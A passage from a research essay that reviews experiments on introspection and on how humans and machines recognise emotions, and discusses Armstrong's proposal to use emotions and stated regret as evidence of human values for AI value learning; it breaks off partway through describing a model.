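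The interviewer knew which photographs were wrong, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked that she gave no hints about the faces. A more serious limitation is that the students had spent up to 45 minutes recalling one face before they saw another. Their success shows that guided recall preserves the memory of a choice. It is weaker evidence that they described their reasons correctly, because nobody had independently measured those reasons. *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview* also warns that putting an experience into words is an intervention, and that these interviews re-enact the experience without fully recovering it. They are also far slower than preference labels, which can take a few seconds each.

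More recent work suggests that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the choice-blindness experiment with 64 people in total, swapping the picture in 8 of 30 trials and afterwards asking people to pick out the swapped pairs. In the version with colour photographs, people pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time but identified 84% later. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the trials, yet later identified between six and seven of the eight on average. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after swaps they did not mention.

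Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about 65% of the swaps they failed to report. The figure was 83% for the colour photographs but only 29% for the black-and-white faces, which were much closer to the original material. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so the later test may have missed some swaps that people noticed. Their pupils widened even when they neither mentioned nor identified the swap. Swaps made by card trick may also produce different results from swaps made on a computer, since a person who trusts the experimenter has more reason to doubt their own memory.

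These findings suggest that people are more self-aware than they seemed, but their statements are no more reliable. Eight of the ten people who never mentioned a swap said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. Anyone who believed those reasons would have been misled, whether or not the speakers knew the reasons were false.

### A hundred choices between homes

People in the stocking and photograph experiments often had little basis for choosing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices where participants could see the likely reasons. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, using a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another group chose between real films on attributes such as plot and dialogue, and then had to watch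 the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and answered questions about how they had combined them. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. The studies included 1,144 people, counting the observers described below.

To check the answers, Morris and colleagues had to work out from the 100 choices how each person had really chosen. They gave each attribute a weight between −1 and 1 for how much it counted, and each home a score between 0 and 1 on every attribute. The full calculation is then

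value of a home = the sum, over all attributes, of weight × score

Suppose size has a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality has a weight of 0.20, and nothing else matters. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.25 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 for size and 0.75 for its kitchen. A is worth 0.425 and B is worth 0.375, so A is slightly better.

People often simplify this calculation, and the researchers allowed for three shortcuts. The first is to decide on a single attribute. For example, someone who looked only at size would also choose A. The second is to count every attribute one cares about equally, in which case B scores higher, 1.05 to 0.75. The third is to note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. The third shortcut can be combined with either of the others, so there are six possible methods, including the full calculation.

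The noisy-rationality formula turned these values into probabilities of choosing each home, with a separate β for each person. Morris and colleagues then estimated which weights and which method best explained each person's choices, with a penalty for methods flexible enough to fit almost anything. In tests on simulated choosers, the procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the choosers. Only 40% of the real participants used the full calculation. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used it, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

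The table gives the main results. The two groups who chose between homes differed in whether everyone saw the same pairs.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
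| Named the full method correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect correlation between their reported and fitted weights. Leaving them out lowers the averages slightly. The films were a harder test because only 15% of people used a single attribute. For someone with a correlation of 0.57, the reported weights account for about a third of the variation in the fitted weights (0.57² is about 0.32), which is useful evidence but far from full self-knowledge. People were less accurate about the method they used to choose. They named the right one two to three times as often as they would have by guessing, but more than half got it wrong.

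People reported their weights more accurately than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and the highest, made by three of them, was 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average. The experts also predicted that 36% of people would name their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

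By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these results show awareness only if people described their own choices more accurately than observers did. Each observer followed all 100 choices of one participant and earned a bonus for accurately describing that person's weights and method. Participants had earned nothing for accuracy, yet their reports explained twice as much of the variance in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. The ratios were the same for reports of the shortcuts.

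Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, but concede that participants could have drawn on other private knowledge, such as memories of homes they had chosen. Two findings count against this alternative. People with more experience choosing homes or films did not describe their choices more accurately, and observers were no more accurate when they were demographically similar to the person they watched.

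Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including attention, reasoning ability, experience and how insightful people considered themselves, predicted who would be accurate. Differences in people's methods, in how well the models fitted and in how well people understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest may be noise, because each person's correlation depends on only nine attributes. Still, a system that learns from what people say about themselves would have to check each person's statements against their choices, because asking people how insightful they are would not identify the accurate ones.

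### What each experiment could detect

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the influences on them were noticeable and plausible, as the attributes in a table are. They knew of studies in which clinicians and stockbrokers had described, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave each factor. They attributed this to rules learned in training, and called for comparisons with what people believed about a colleague's weights. The people choosing films had no such training and still did much better than their observers, which is good evidence against the broad claim that people know no more about their reasons than outsiders do.

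This study does not overturn the stocking result, however. Morris and colleagues shuffled the positions of the homes and fitted weights only to the nine attributes, so a preference for the right-hand side would have looked like noise. They also excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. Someone could report all nine weights perfectly without knowing that she favours whatever is on the right. Such a bias has the most effect when the options are nearly identical, and a wrong choice then usually does little harm.

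The photograph experiments test whether people remember a choice between two strangers' faces and will speak up when something seems wrong. People seem to notice more often that their choice has been swapped when the options are familiar or matter to them. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and detected about 85% of the swaps.

The smoker could probably explain fairly accurately why she buys one brand and not another, since she can compare their prices and tastes. It is harder for her to explain why she bought any cigarettes on Monday. Several possible causes, such as the display behind the till and the stressful day, are features of her situation, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be particularly bad at judging the influence of context. She may also prefer an answer that makes her look better. In *Self-Knowledge*,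 Wilson and Dunn count personal motives among the obstacles to knowing oneself, but they think a more common obstacle is that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness.

Even when people choose between options with visible attributes, the high correlations may not carry over to ordinary life. People rarely choose from a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute's influence may be harder to notice when the attribute isn't listed explicitly. They expect reports to be less accurate for choices about other people, where someone may not want to know or admit her biases.

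### Accurate reasons for a bad choice

Even if the smoker reported her reasons perfectly, her report would not show whether the purchase served her values. The weights are fitted to people's choices using the noisy-rationality formula, so a high correlation between fitted and reported weights shows only that people know what influenced their choices. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.9 and traffic almost none, reports both correctly, and then finds that she can't sleep beside a main road. Her misjudgement about traffic affected her choices and her report in the same way, so the correlation between her fitted and reported weights is still close to 1.

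Such a report is still useful because it is evidence about her planner. An accurate account of how Alice decided to call in the poker hand would help show whether she wanted the money or Bob. If the smoker says truthfully that at the counter she thought only about the next ten minutes, an observer has some reason to suspect a mistake. But the observer also has to make the normative assumption that ignoring the later consequences of a choice is a mistake.

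After describing each shortcut, Morris and colleagues asked participants whether they had used it and whether they thought they should. They have not published an analysis of the answers to the second question alongside their other results.

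## How accurately people recognise emotions

Armstrong's proposal depends on people being better than chance at emotion recognition, which means judging what someone feels from their expression, speech or situation. On average they are, but by a much smaller margin for genuine expressions than for acted ones, and for some emotions the margin disappears. People also make mistakes about their own feelings, and it is hard to establish whether anyone has judged a feeling correctly.

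### Acted and genuine faces

In most experiments, people see a face posing an emotion and pick a label from a short list. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, put the usual score on such tests at 60–80%. For spontaneous expressions, which people make without instructions while they watch a film or play a game, earlier studies had reported scores from 15% to 65%. Krumhuber and colleagues tested 124 observers on clips from nine posed collections and five spontaneous ones. The observers were right 65% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among six emotions, and they did better on the posed clips.

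Posed expressions are easier to recognise partly because they look like the textbook version of each emotion. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) cites a recent meta-analysis which found that more than 75% of spontaneous expressions do not match that version.

Different collections also use different people and cameras, which could explain some of the gap. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, avoided that problem by filming the same Dutch and Chinese volunteers twice. The volunteers first retold events in which they had felt each of eight emotions, then posed the same emotions without speaking. Across three studies, 2,408 people watched the muted clips and recognised the posed emotions much better than the spontaneous ones. They also recognised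 negative emotions more easily than positive ones in the posed clips, but less easily in the spontaneous clips. Experiments with actors can therefore mislead about both how well people recognise emotions and which emotions they recognise best.

In a follow-up, *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (2025), the same team kept only the clips that viewers from the volunteer's own culture recognised more often than chance. They kept 267 of the 325 posed Dutch clips (82%) but only 207 of the 330 spontaneous ones (63%). However, retelling an event may produce fainter expressions than living through it. The Dutch volunteers rated the intensity of their feelings at 5.6 out of 10 on average while they talked, compared with 8.0 for the original events.

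Among the 1,500 people in the follow-up, Dutch viewers did at least as well as Chinese viewers even on Chinese faces. The team had expected viewers to be better at reading faces from their own culture. Differences between the sexes are also small. Hall, Gunnery and Schlegel (2025), in *Gender and Accuracy in Decoding Affect Cues*, combined 1,011 studies and found that women and girls do better by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

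The differences between emotions are much larger. For *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025), Simhon, Meiran and colleagues filmed 110 students watching short videos chosen to produce disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. Ten judges each watched 100 of the recordings, 20 from every category, and guessed which kind of video the student was watching. A machine-learning classifier did the same task using footage from an ordinary camera and from near-infrared and thermal cameras, which pick up changes in blood flow and skin temperature. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

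| What the student was watching | Judges correct | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 44% | 41% |
| Neutral | 44% | 44% |
| Amusement | 33% | 34% |
| Fear | 19% | 40% |
| Sexual desire | 17% | 60% |
| Average | 32% | 44% |

On average the judges did clearly better than chance, but on fear and sexual desire they did about as well as if they had guessed. Ten judges from a single laboratory are a small sample, and the students had little reason to show their feelings, since they were alone, with their chins on a rest, watching clips that lasted about seven seconds. The smoker's friend may have more to go on, because he is sitting across a table from someone who wants to communicate. But none of these experiments included regret as an option, so they don't show that people can tell it from tiredness or politeness, as the friend has to do.

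### Guessing what someone is reacting to

The friend also needs to know what the smoker's expression is about. The smoker could look unhappy because she bought the cigarettes or because she had a stressful day before buying them. Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, tested this kind of judgement with a British game show, *Golden Balls*, in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged about $25,600. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

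The researchers cut 88 silent five-second clips of players learning the result, and 93 people guessed what each player and their opponent had chosen. They were right 36.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing at random, and nobody got more than 53%. Observers were right 54% of the time when both players had split, but only 16% of the time when both had stolen, which is well below chance. In those cases they did even worse when they felt most confident. Most of them thought these players had shared the jackpot, when both had won nothing.

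Houlihan and colleagues think the observers first judged what the player was feeling, and then asked which result would make somebody feel that way. A model built on this idea predicted 34% accuracy and reproduced most of the mistakes, although the researchers did not tune it to the observers' guesses. If this explanation is right, the mistakes come partly from wrong expectations about how people feel after each result. The mistakes would then be systematic, because observers who share those expectations would make the same ones.

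People sometimes cannot tell even good feelings from bad without context. *Leveraging facial expressions and contextual information to investigate opaque representations of emotions* (Anzellotti, Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2012 experiment by Aviezer, Trope and Todorov in which people could not tell faces showing extreme joy from faces showing extreme disappointment. When the faces were paired with a positive or negative context, people relied mostly on the context.

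Knowing the situation can help people judge an emotion more than seeing the face does. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley asked people to predict how a stranger had felt about each of 50 pictures. According to PsyPost's *To understand others' minds, 'being' them beats reading them* (2017), a webcam filmed 12 people as they rated their feelings, and 73 others tried to predict the ratings from the recordings, the pictures or both. The predictors were much more accurate when they saw the pictures, and adding the recordings did not help. Predictions were still better with the pictures in a later experiment where the people on film tried to be as readable as possible. Yet when predictors could choose before each trial, they asked for the picture only about 48% of the time.

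This works because most people react to a picture in similar ways. It would work less well for the smoker, because her feelings about buying cigarettes depend on whether she wants to quit. A friend who has tried to quit and relapsed would have relevant experience, but a friend who has only imagined doing so might not. *Perspective mistaking* reports experiments in which people tried to adopt another person's point of view before judging, for example, that person's emotions or whether they were lying. Most people in a pretest expected this to help, but the experiments showed no consistent evidence that it did, and if anything it made people less accurate.

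### Overrating other people's feelings

Someone who recognises the right emotion can still misjudge its strength. In *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, Genzer, Rubin and colleagues compared observers' ratings of people's emotions with those people's own ratings, in a survey and seven studies with 2,866 participants in total. Observers generally rated the emotions as more intense than the people feeling them did, especially negative emotions.

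In one study, 201 Americans read 20 short accounts of unpleasant or neutral experiences. They overrated the writers' negative emotions by 0.40 points on average, about half a standard deviation, but showed no reliable bias for positive ones. In another, 1,219 Israelis watched videos of people telling emotional stories from their own lives, and overrated negative emotions by 0.74 points and positive ones by 0.11. The bias also appeared in live conversations, and was larger between strangers than between romantic partners. People don't seem to know about this bias, since in a survey they said they judged others' feelings fairly accurately and that others underestimated theirs.

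Genzer and colleagues suggest that the bias may be useful, because overlooking someone's distress can do more harm than overestimating it. Strangers who overrated a speaker's feelings responded with more empathy, and among couples, moderate overrating of negative emotions was associated with greater satisfaction. But a system that learned to recognise emotions from observers' judgments would inherit the bias. For example, it could record the smoker's slight regret as something closer to remorse.

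### Averaging over many faces

The largest study of how facial expressions relate to feelings found a strong link, but mostly for groups. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos. They used descriptions of the expressions, made by human raters and a neural network, to predict the average feelings people reported for each video.

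With one person's face per video, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who had watched a video, it rose to 0.70 and 0.80. In the American data, that is the difference between explaining about 7% of the variation in feelings and about half of it. The higher figures include a statistical correction, so they estimate what very large groups would show. They may also be flattering, because the instructions told participants to use their faces expressively. (Cowen works at Hume AI, whose products include a commercial model for reading facial expressions.)

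Averaging helps because people react very differently to the same video, and these differences largely cancel out. This is useful for learning how a film affects audiences. But the friend wants to know how one woman feels about one packet of cigarettes, and averaging over other people's faces would remove the differences he cares about.

### Recognising one's own feelings

The smoker has information about her feelings that her friend lacks, such as memories and bodily sensations. Watching her own facial expressions would not add much. In the last of the picture experiments, people tried to work out how they had felt about the pictures a month earlier. As PsyPost reports, they expected to do better by watching recordings of their own expressions, but were more accurate when they looked at the pictures again.

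Some people have lasting difficulty identifying and describing their feelings, a trait called alexithymia. The standard measure is the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire with 20 statements such as "I am often confused about what emotion I am feeling". Scores range from 20 to 100, and researchers usually count 61 or more as alexithymia. By that standard, Salminen and colleagues (1999) found it in 13% of a sample of 1,285 Finns. A later survey of 5,454 Finnish adults by Mattila and colleagues (2006) and a German survey by Franz and colleagues (2008) both put it at about 10%. These estimates are similar, but they depend on the cutoff chosen on a continuous scale. The questionnaire also relies on people being aware of their difficulty recognising feelings, and people who are depressed tend to score higher.

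People who can name a feeling may still be wrong about its source. In a 1974 experiment, Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron had a woman interview men on either a high, swaying suspension bridge or a solid one nearby, and offer them her telephone number. Of the men who took it, 9 of 18 from the high bridge later called her, compared with 2 of 16 from the solid one. Dutton and Aron concluded that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction. However, the men had chosen which bridge to cross, and bolder men may have been more likely both to pick the high one and to call. Dutton and Aron therefore repeated the comparison using only men who had crossed the high bridge. They interviewed some on the bridge and others after they had had time to calm down, and again found that more of the men interviewed on the bridge called.

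Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer argued in 1962, after injecting volunteers with adrenaline, that people decide which emotion they are feeling by looking for an explanation of their arousal. Later work supports a weaker version of this idea. In 1979, Marshall and Zimbardo, and separately Maslach, tried to reproduce the 1962 results and failed. In both studies, people whose arousal had no obvious explanation tended to feel bad whatever the mood around them. Rainer Reisenzein's 1983 review concluded that arousal from an unrelated source can strengthen an emotion, but found little support for the rest of the theory. In 1998, Foster and colleagues combined 33 experiments and found that arousal increased attraction even when people knew where the arousal came from, so mistakes about the source cannot be the whole explanation. It is therefore plausible that the restlessness of withdrawal strengthens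 a regret the smoker already feels, but less plausible that withdrawal alone would create one.

People make more consistent errors when they predict their future feelings. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the first few years after a decision about tenure, a permanent post. On a seven-point scale, they expected to average about 3.4 if they were denied it. Former colleagues who had been denied tenure in the previous five years averaged about 4.7, not reliably lower than those who had received it. Many later studies have also found that people overestimate how much an event will affect them.

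Researchers disagree about how badly people predict their own feelings. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent error arises because researchers ask people to predict how they will feel about an event, but later ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error also appears when the questions match. A 2012 meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling found a correlation of about 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings, so people who expect to be more upset than others tend to be somewhat more upset. If the smoker bought her cigarettes because she expected a miserable evening without them, when it would only have been dull, her purchase reflects a bad forecast more than a love of smoking.

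### What counts as the right answer

To score people's judgements of emotion, researchers need a correct answer to compare them with. Hall and colleagues list the usual choices: the emotion that somebody meant to express, the person's own report, the event that caused the reaction, and agreement among observers. Most tests use the first. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, object that someone posing an expression does not feel the emotion, so the viewer has no feeling to identify. In their view, a high score on such a test shows that people interpret faces in the same way, but not whether they know what others feel.

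A person's own report at least concerns a real feeling, but if people misread themselves, some of the errors that researchers attribute to observers are actually in the self-reports. Genzer and colleagues' participants may have overrated other people's emotions, or those people may have understated them. Genzer and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely because the gap appeared almost everywhere, whereas people play down their distress in some settings to seem tough and exaggerate it in others to win support. The argument is reasonable, but it would fail if people generally understated what they feel, and the researchers accept that their results allow both explanations.

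Scoring against the event avoids this difficulty, since whether a player on *Golden Balls* won the jackpot is on record. But it only tests whether observers can tell what happened, and people react to the same event in different ways. In Simhon and colleagues' experiment, the students' own reports matched the intended category of the video 71% of the time. A judge who agreed with every student's report would therefore have been marked wrong on 29% of the recordings, for example when a student was not afraid of a snake.

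Few people can control their blood flow to hide what they feel, so physiological measurements look more objective, but researchers still have to work out which pattern goes with which emotion. Simhon and colleagues trained their classifier on the categories of the videos, and other researchers match their measurements to what people say they feel. The results for fear and sexual desire suggest that physiological measurements can reveal feelings that a face hides, but they cannot show which of the other standards is right.

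Agreement among observers is the easiest standard to apply and the weakest. When Houlihan and colleagues asked people to rate the emotions of the *Golden Balls* players, one person's ratings typically correlated at 0.66 with the average of everyone else's, but other people watching the same clips were usually wrong about what had just happened to the player. Dawel and colleagues make a similar comparison with first impressions. People's judgements of who looks trustworthy affect elections and criminal sentences, but they are poor guides to who behaves well.

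### Machines on the same tests

Until recently, people were usually better than machines at recognising emotions from faces. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, published in 2020, human observers recognised 72% of expressions and the eight programs between 48% and 62%. Most of the programs did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. In Krumhuber and colleagues' study from the same year, however, people did no better than software, and both scored about 65%.

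Language models have since outscored the average person on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. The models averaged 81%, compared with a human average of 56% taken from the studies that originally validated the tests. Test-takers read descriptions of situations and judge what someone probably feels or what would help, so the tests measure knowledge of how emotions usually work. A model could correctly answer that people who relapse generally regret it and still be unable to tell whether a particular smoker does.

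Results on faces depend on how researchers ask the question. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that take both images and text on 2,500 portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and focused on the five emotions the experts agreed on most. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.468. When the models wrote out their ratings, they agreed with an individual expert at 0.425 on average. The researchers then asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability the model gave to "yes". The average rose to 0.553, and every model agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. Only one model came out ahead against a stricter standard, the average of three experts.

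This is strong evidence that the models have learned to interpret faces the way experts do, but not that they detect feelings, because an image generator made the portraits and there were no feelings to detect. The experts were also not a very reliable standard. Their agreement with each other was only 0.163 across the other 35 emotions, and slightly below chance on whether a face showed interest.

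Machines are less accurate when judged against what people say they feel. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) compared a facial-recognition module's output with what people talking to the system said they felt. The module matched their reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. It classified 25 of about 40 expressions as disgust or anger, while the users mostly said they were happy, calm or attentive. The study was small and did not test one of the new vision-language models, so it shows only that one working system can perform this badly.

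Simhon and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of people and machines on genuine reactions. Their classifier scored 44% and the human judges 32%. Its whole advantage came from fear and sexual desire, where it may have used signals that people cannot see. None of these studies gave human judges and a current vision-language model the same genuine expressions and scored both against what the people on film said they felt. Doing so would test much more directly whether a system can recognise emotions as well as people do.

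## Using emotion and regret as evidence of what someone values

Even if a system recognised the smoker's regret as well as her friend does, it would still need a rule for inferring her values from it. Armstrong wants to base that rule on how people judge values, since they seem to use emotions to decide which of someone's choices reflect what that person cares about.

*Normative assumptions* starts with an easier idea, asking people what they value. Developers could collect a huge number of statements about values, along with people's judgements of which statements are honest, and train a system on both. Armstrong thinks the resulting definition of human values would be better than nothing, but would probably fail badly in unusual cases. The judgements of honesty don't solve the problem, because they are only more statements. A man who is wrong when he says he isn't racist may be just as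 wrong when he adds that he is telling the truth. If somebody else judges his statement, that person's biases can affect the judgement instead.

### Choosing the categories before reading the answers

Armstrong therefore proposed that developers first choose the main emotions and narratives they care about. A narrative is a story people tell about themselves or others; the smoker's might be that she is a sensible woman with one bad habit. The developers train a system to recognise these emotions and narratives, accepting that it will make mistakes. Only after that do they give it the large collection of answers to interpret and let it ask its own questions. The system draws its own conclusions without being told which answers are true, and people correct them, often using the categories they started with.

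For the smoker, the categories might include regret, craving and embarrassment. A system that had learned to recognise them could give "I wish I hadn't" more weight when she sounded regretful than when she was grinning. It could also ask whether she had felt the same after the last packet. If it concluded that she valued quitting, she or her friend could say whether that seemed right.

Armstrong fixes the categories first because he expects them to push the system towards interpretations that people find acceptable. The categories contain hints about what people consider important and what they consider accidental, and a system that found its own categories might miss these hints. He also suspects fixing them first is less likely to produce pathological behaviour, and hopes it could uncover subconscious preferences that people would endorse if they knew about them. These are hunches, and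 he reports no experiment that compares the two orders.

Armstrong acknowledges that people have to label the emotions too, so the system is still learning from human answers. He says the same is true of everything developers train a system on. But methods that all rely on human answers can still differ in how well they work, because people's feedback is more useful for some distinctions than for others. His argument therefore depends on people judging emotions better than they judge honesty or values directly. Whether they do so for regret is an open question, since the recognition experiments did not include it.

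Much also depends on which categories the developers choose. Armstrong mentions honour, which used to be a more popular category than it is now. A system trained to recognise honour might treat a man's decision to fight a duel as an expression of his values, while a system trained without that category might treat it as a dangerous compulsion. Armstrong accepts that different people and cultures would choose very different categories.

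### A random number, an insult and an audience

According to Armstrong, emotions also help people to separate biases from values. People call a change in someone's preferences irrational only when something irrelevant caused it. Nobody is shocked, for example, that Armstrong prefers cereal to curry most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch. An account of rationality therefore needs a theory of what is irrelevant as well as the rules of logic, and a record of choices doesn't supply that theory.

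Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the usual version, people who have just heard a low random number offer less for a product. Almost everyone regards this as a bias, and Armstrong has yet to hear anyone argue that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. In the second version, the seller insults or compliments the buyer, and Armstrong would bet that some people pay more after a compliment. The third version is the same as the second, except that the buyers know the exchange will be broadcast to the world.

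In all three cases, something other than the product changes the offer, but Armstrong classes the effect of the random number as a bias, the effect of the broadcast insult as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult as somewhere in between. He thinks the difference comes from the stories people tell about themselves. The laboratory is calm and the number is unrelated to anything the buyer cares about, so the buyer's story contains no reason for the lower offer. An insult stirs up strong feelings, an audience adds social judgement, and people accept both as good reasons. Their stories also tend to contain a few complex emotions rather than many small preferences. They see an isolated preference as a quirk they could lose without becoming a different person.

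A commenter made a similar point about money pumps, which are series of trades that steadily take money from someone with inconsistent preferences. Someone who enjoyed the trades could sensibly pay for them, just as someone who loved hearing random numbers could pay to be anchored. A money pump therefore doesn't prove irrationality on its own, although people treat it as proof. We call these behaviors biases because people don't care about the trades or the numbers, and we know that from psychology rather than from their choices.

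A strong emotion can't be the whole test, though. A craving is at least as strong as hurt pride, so by that test Monday's purchase would express the smoker's values, but most people would put it down to weakness. A buyer who overpays because the seller flattered him may also feel foolish the next day. The test seems to be whether the emotion fits a narrative that the person accepts, and in the smoker's narrative her cravings are an intrusion. If so, whether a choice expresses someone's values depends more on narratives than on emotions, and narratives are probably harder to recognise because they don't show on someone's face. Armstrong admits that all this is vague and that somebody else could classify the three cases differently by appealing to other narratives.

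### The sword and the phone

Of the emotions, Armstrong worked out the consequences of regret in the most detail. In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or a phone, and afterwards says that she is either happy or unhappy with her gift. Suppose she would say "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. Armstrong treats these words as actions with no meaning of their own. He considers only two planners, a fully rational one that maximises reward and a fully anti-rational one that minimises it.

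Three numbers describe her reward function:

- *a* is the extra reward from getting the sword instead of the phone.
- *s* is the extra reward from saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" after the sword.
- *t* is the extra reward from saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" after the phone.

(Armstrong splits *s* and *t* into a general taste for saying "happy" and a taste that depends on the gift, but the split makes no difference here.) If she is rational, *s* must be positive and *t* negative, because she says "happy" only after the sword. If she is anti-rational, *s* must be negative and *t* positive. In either case, her words don't constrain *a*, because chance decided which gift she got.

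| Planner | *a* (sword over phone) | *s* ("happy" after the sword) | *t* ("happy" after the phone) | Fits if stated regret is accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | positive | positive | negative | yes |
| Rational | negative | positive | negative | no |
| Anti-rational | positive | negative | positive | yes |
| Anti-rational | negative | negative | positive | no |

If we add the normative assumption that expressions of regret are accurate, her complaint about the phone means that she values the sword more, so *a* must be positive. This leaves two of the four possibilities, one of which is odd. In it, she wants the sword and wants to lie about wanting it, but she is so bad at getting what she wants that she always tells the truth.

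Armstrong then lets her act to raise or lower her chance of getting the sword. If she tries to get it, a planner that is anti-rational about everything no longer fits. The incompetent liar remains possible only with a planner that works properly when she acts and backwards when she speaks. Armstrong argues that such planners are more complex, so a preference for simple explanations can now help, especially across many variations of the experiment. The assumption about regret fixes the sign of *a*, which rules out the reversed pair that made this preference fail before.

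However, the advantage may be small. "She does everything well except speak" is a short exception, and it would fit no matter how many times she spoke honestly. This doesn't matter for choosing her present, because both remaining explanations imply that she wants the sword. It would matter if the system tried to help her in other ways, because it might conclude that she needs help with lying.

A more serious difficulty is that stated regret is only accurate in some situations. Armstrong notes that its accuracy can depend on whether she is speaking in private, whether the gift came from a beloved but formal relative who is standing in front of her, and whether she is talking about the gift at all. An assumption with the right exceptions for all of these situations would be complicated, but without them the system would again have trouble telling values from noise and biases. He suggests asking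 people when they think expressed regret is likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. His later proposal to teach a system about emotions before it interprets any answers addresses the same problem.

### Reasoning from feelings back to desires

Psychologists have modeled mathematically how people make these inferences. In *Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015), a hundred people rated how strongly a stick figure would feel each of eight emotions after spinning a wheel with three cash prizes. Their ratings depended mainly on the size of the prize and how far it was above or below the wheel's average. Falling below the average mattered more than rising above it by the same amount. People would therefore expect the figure to be happier with $60 from a wheel that pays $40 on average than from one that pays $80.

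The researchers then covered the wheel, showed 122 other people the figure's emotions, and asked them how likely each prize was. Bayes's rule gives an answer:

P(prize given emotions) is proportional to P(emotions given prize) × P(prize)

The first group's ratings supplied the first term on the right, and the size of each slice of the wheel supplied the second. The predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's answers. Two random halves of the answers correlated with each other at only about 0.90, so a better model could have improved the predictions only a little.

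In a third experiment, each of 465 people saw a mixture of cases that showed the prize, a computer-drawn face, or both. When they saw both, people combined the two clues roughly as Bayes's rule recommends, giving more weight to whichever pointed more clearly to one feeling. A model that combined the clues this way had a correlation of 0.81 with their ratings, compared with 0.73 for a model that used only the face and 0.69 for one that used only the prize. Happy faces were clearer clues than unhappy ones. If that holds outside the experiment, it would make regret harder to use as evidence of what someone values.

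Reactions can also reveal what someone wanted. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied whether a person wanted, expected and caused an outcome, and asked participants to infer her desires and beliefs from her reaction. Participants could infer her desires in every condition. When she had only watched the outcome happen, how well they inferred her beliefs depended on whether they saw her react to the actual outcome alone or also to the one she expected. Reactions would help explain Alice's call in the poker hand, which could mean she wanted the money or wanted Bob to win. If her face falls when she turns over the winning cards, she probably wanted Bob to win, unless she is a good enough player to fake disappointment.

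The most detailed model is by Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, who returned to *Golden Balls*, the split-or-steal game show. This time observers knew what both players had chosen and predicted how strongly one of them would feel each of 20 emotions, including regret. The model makes the same prediction in three steps:

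1. It infers the player's motives from his choice, using noisy rationality. He may care about money, about not ending up with less than his opponent, about not ending up with more, and about what the audience will think of him on each count. The model also infers what he expected his opponent to do.
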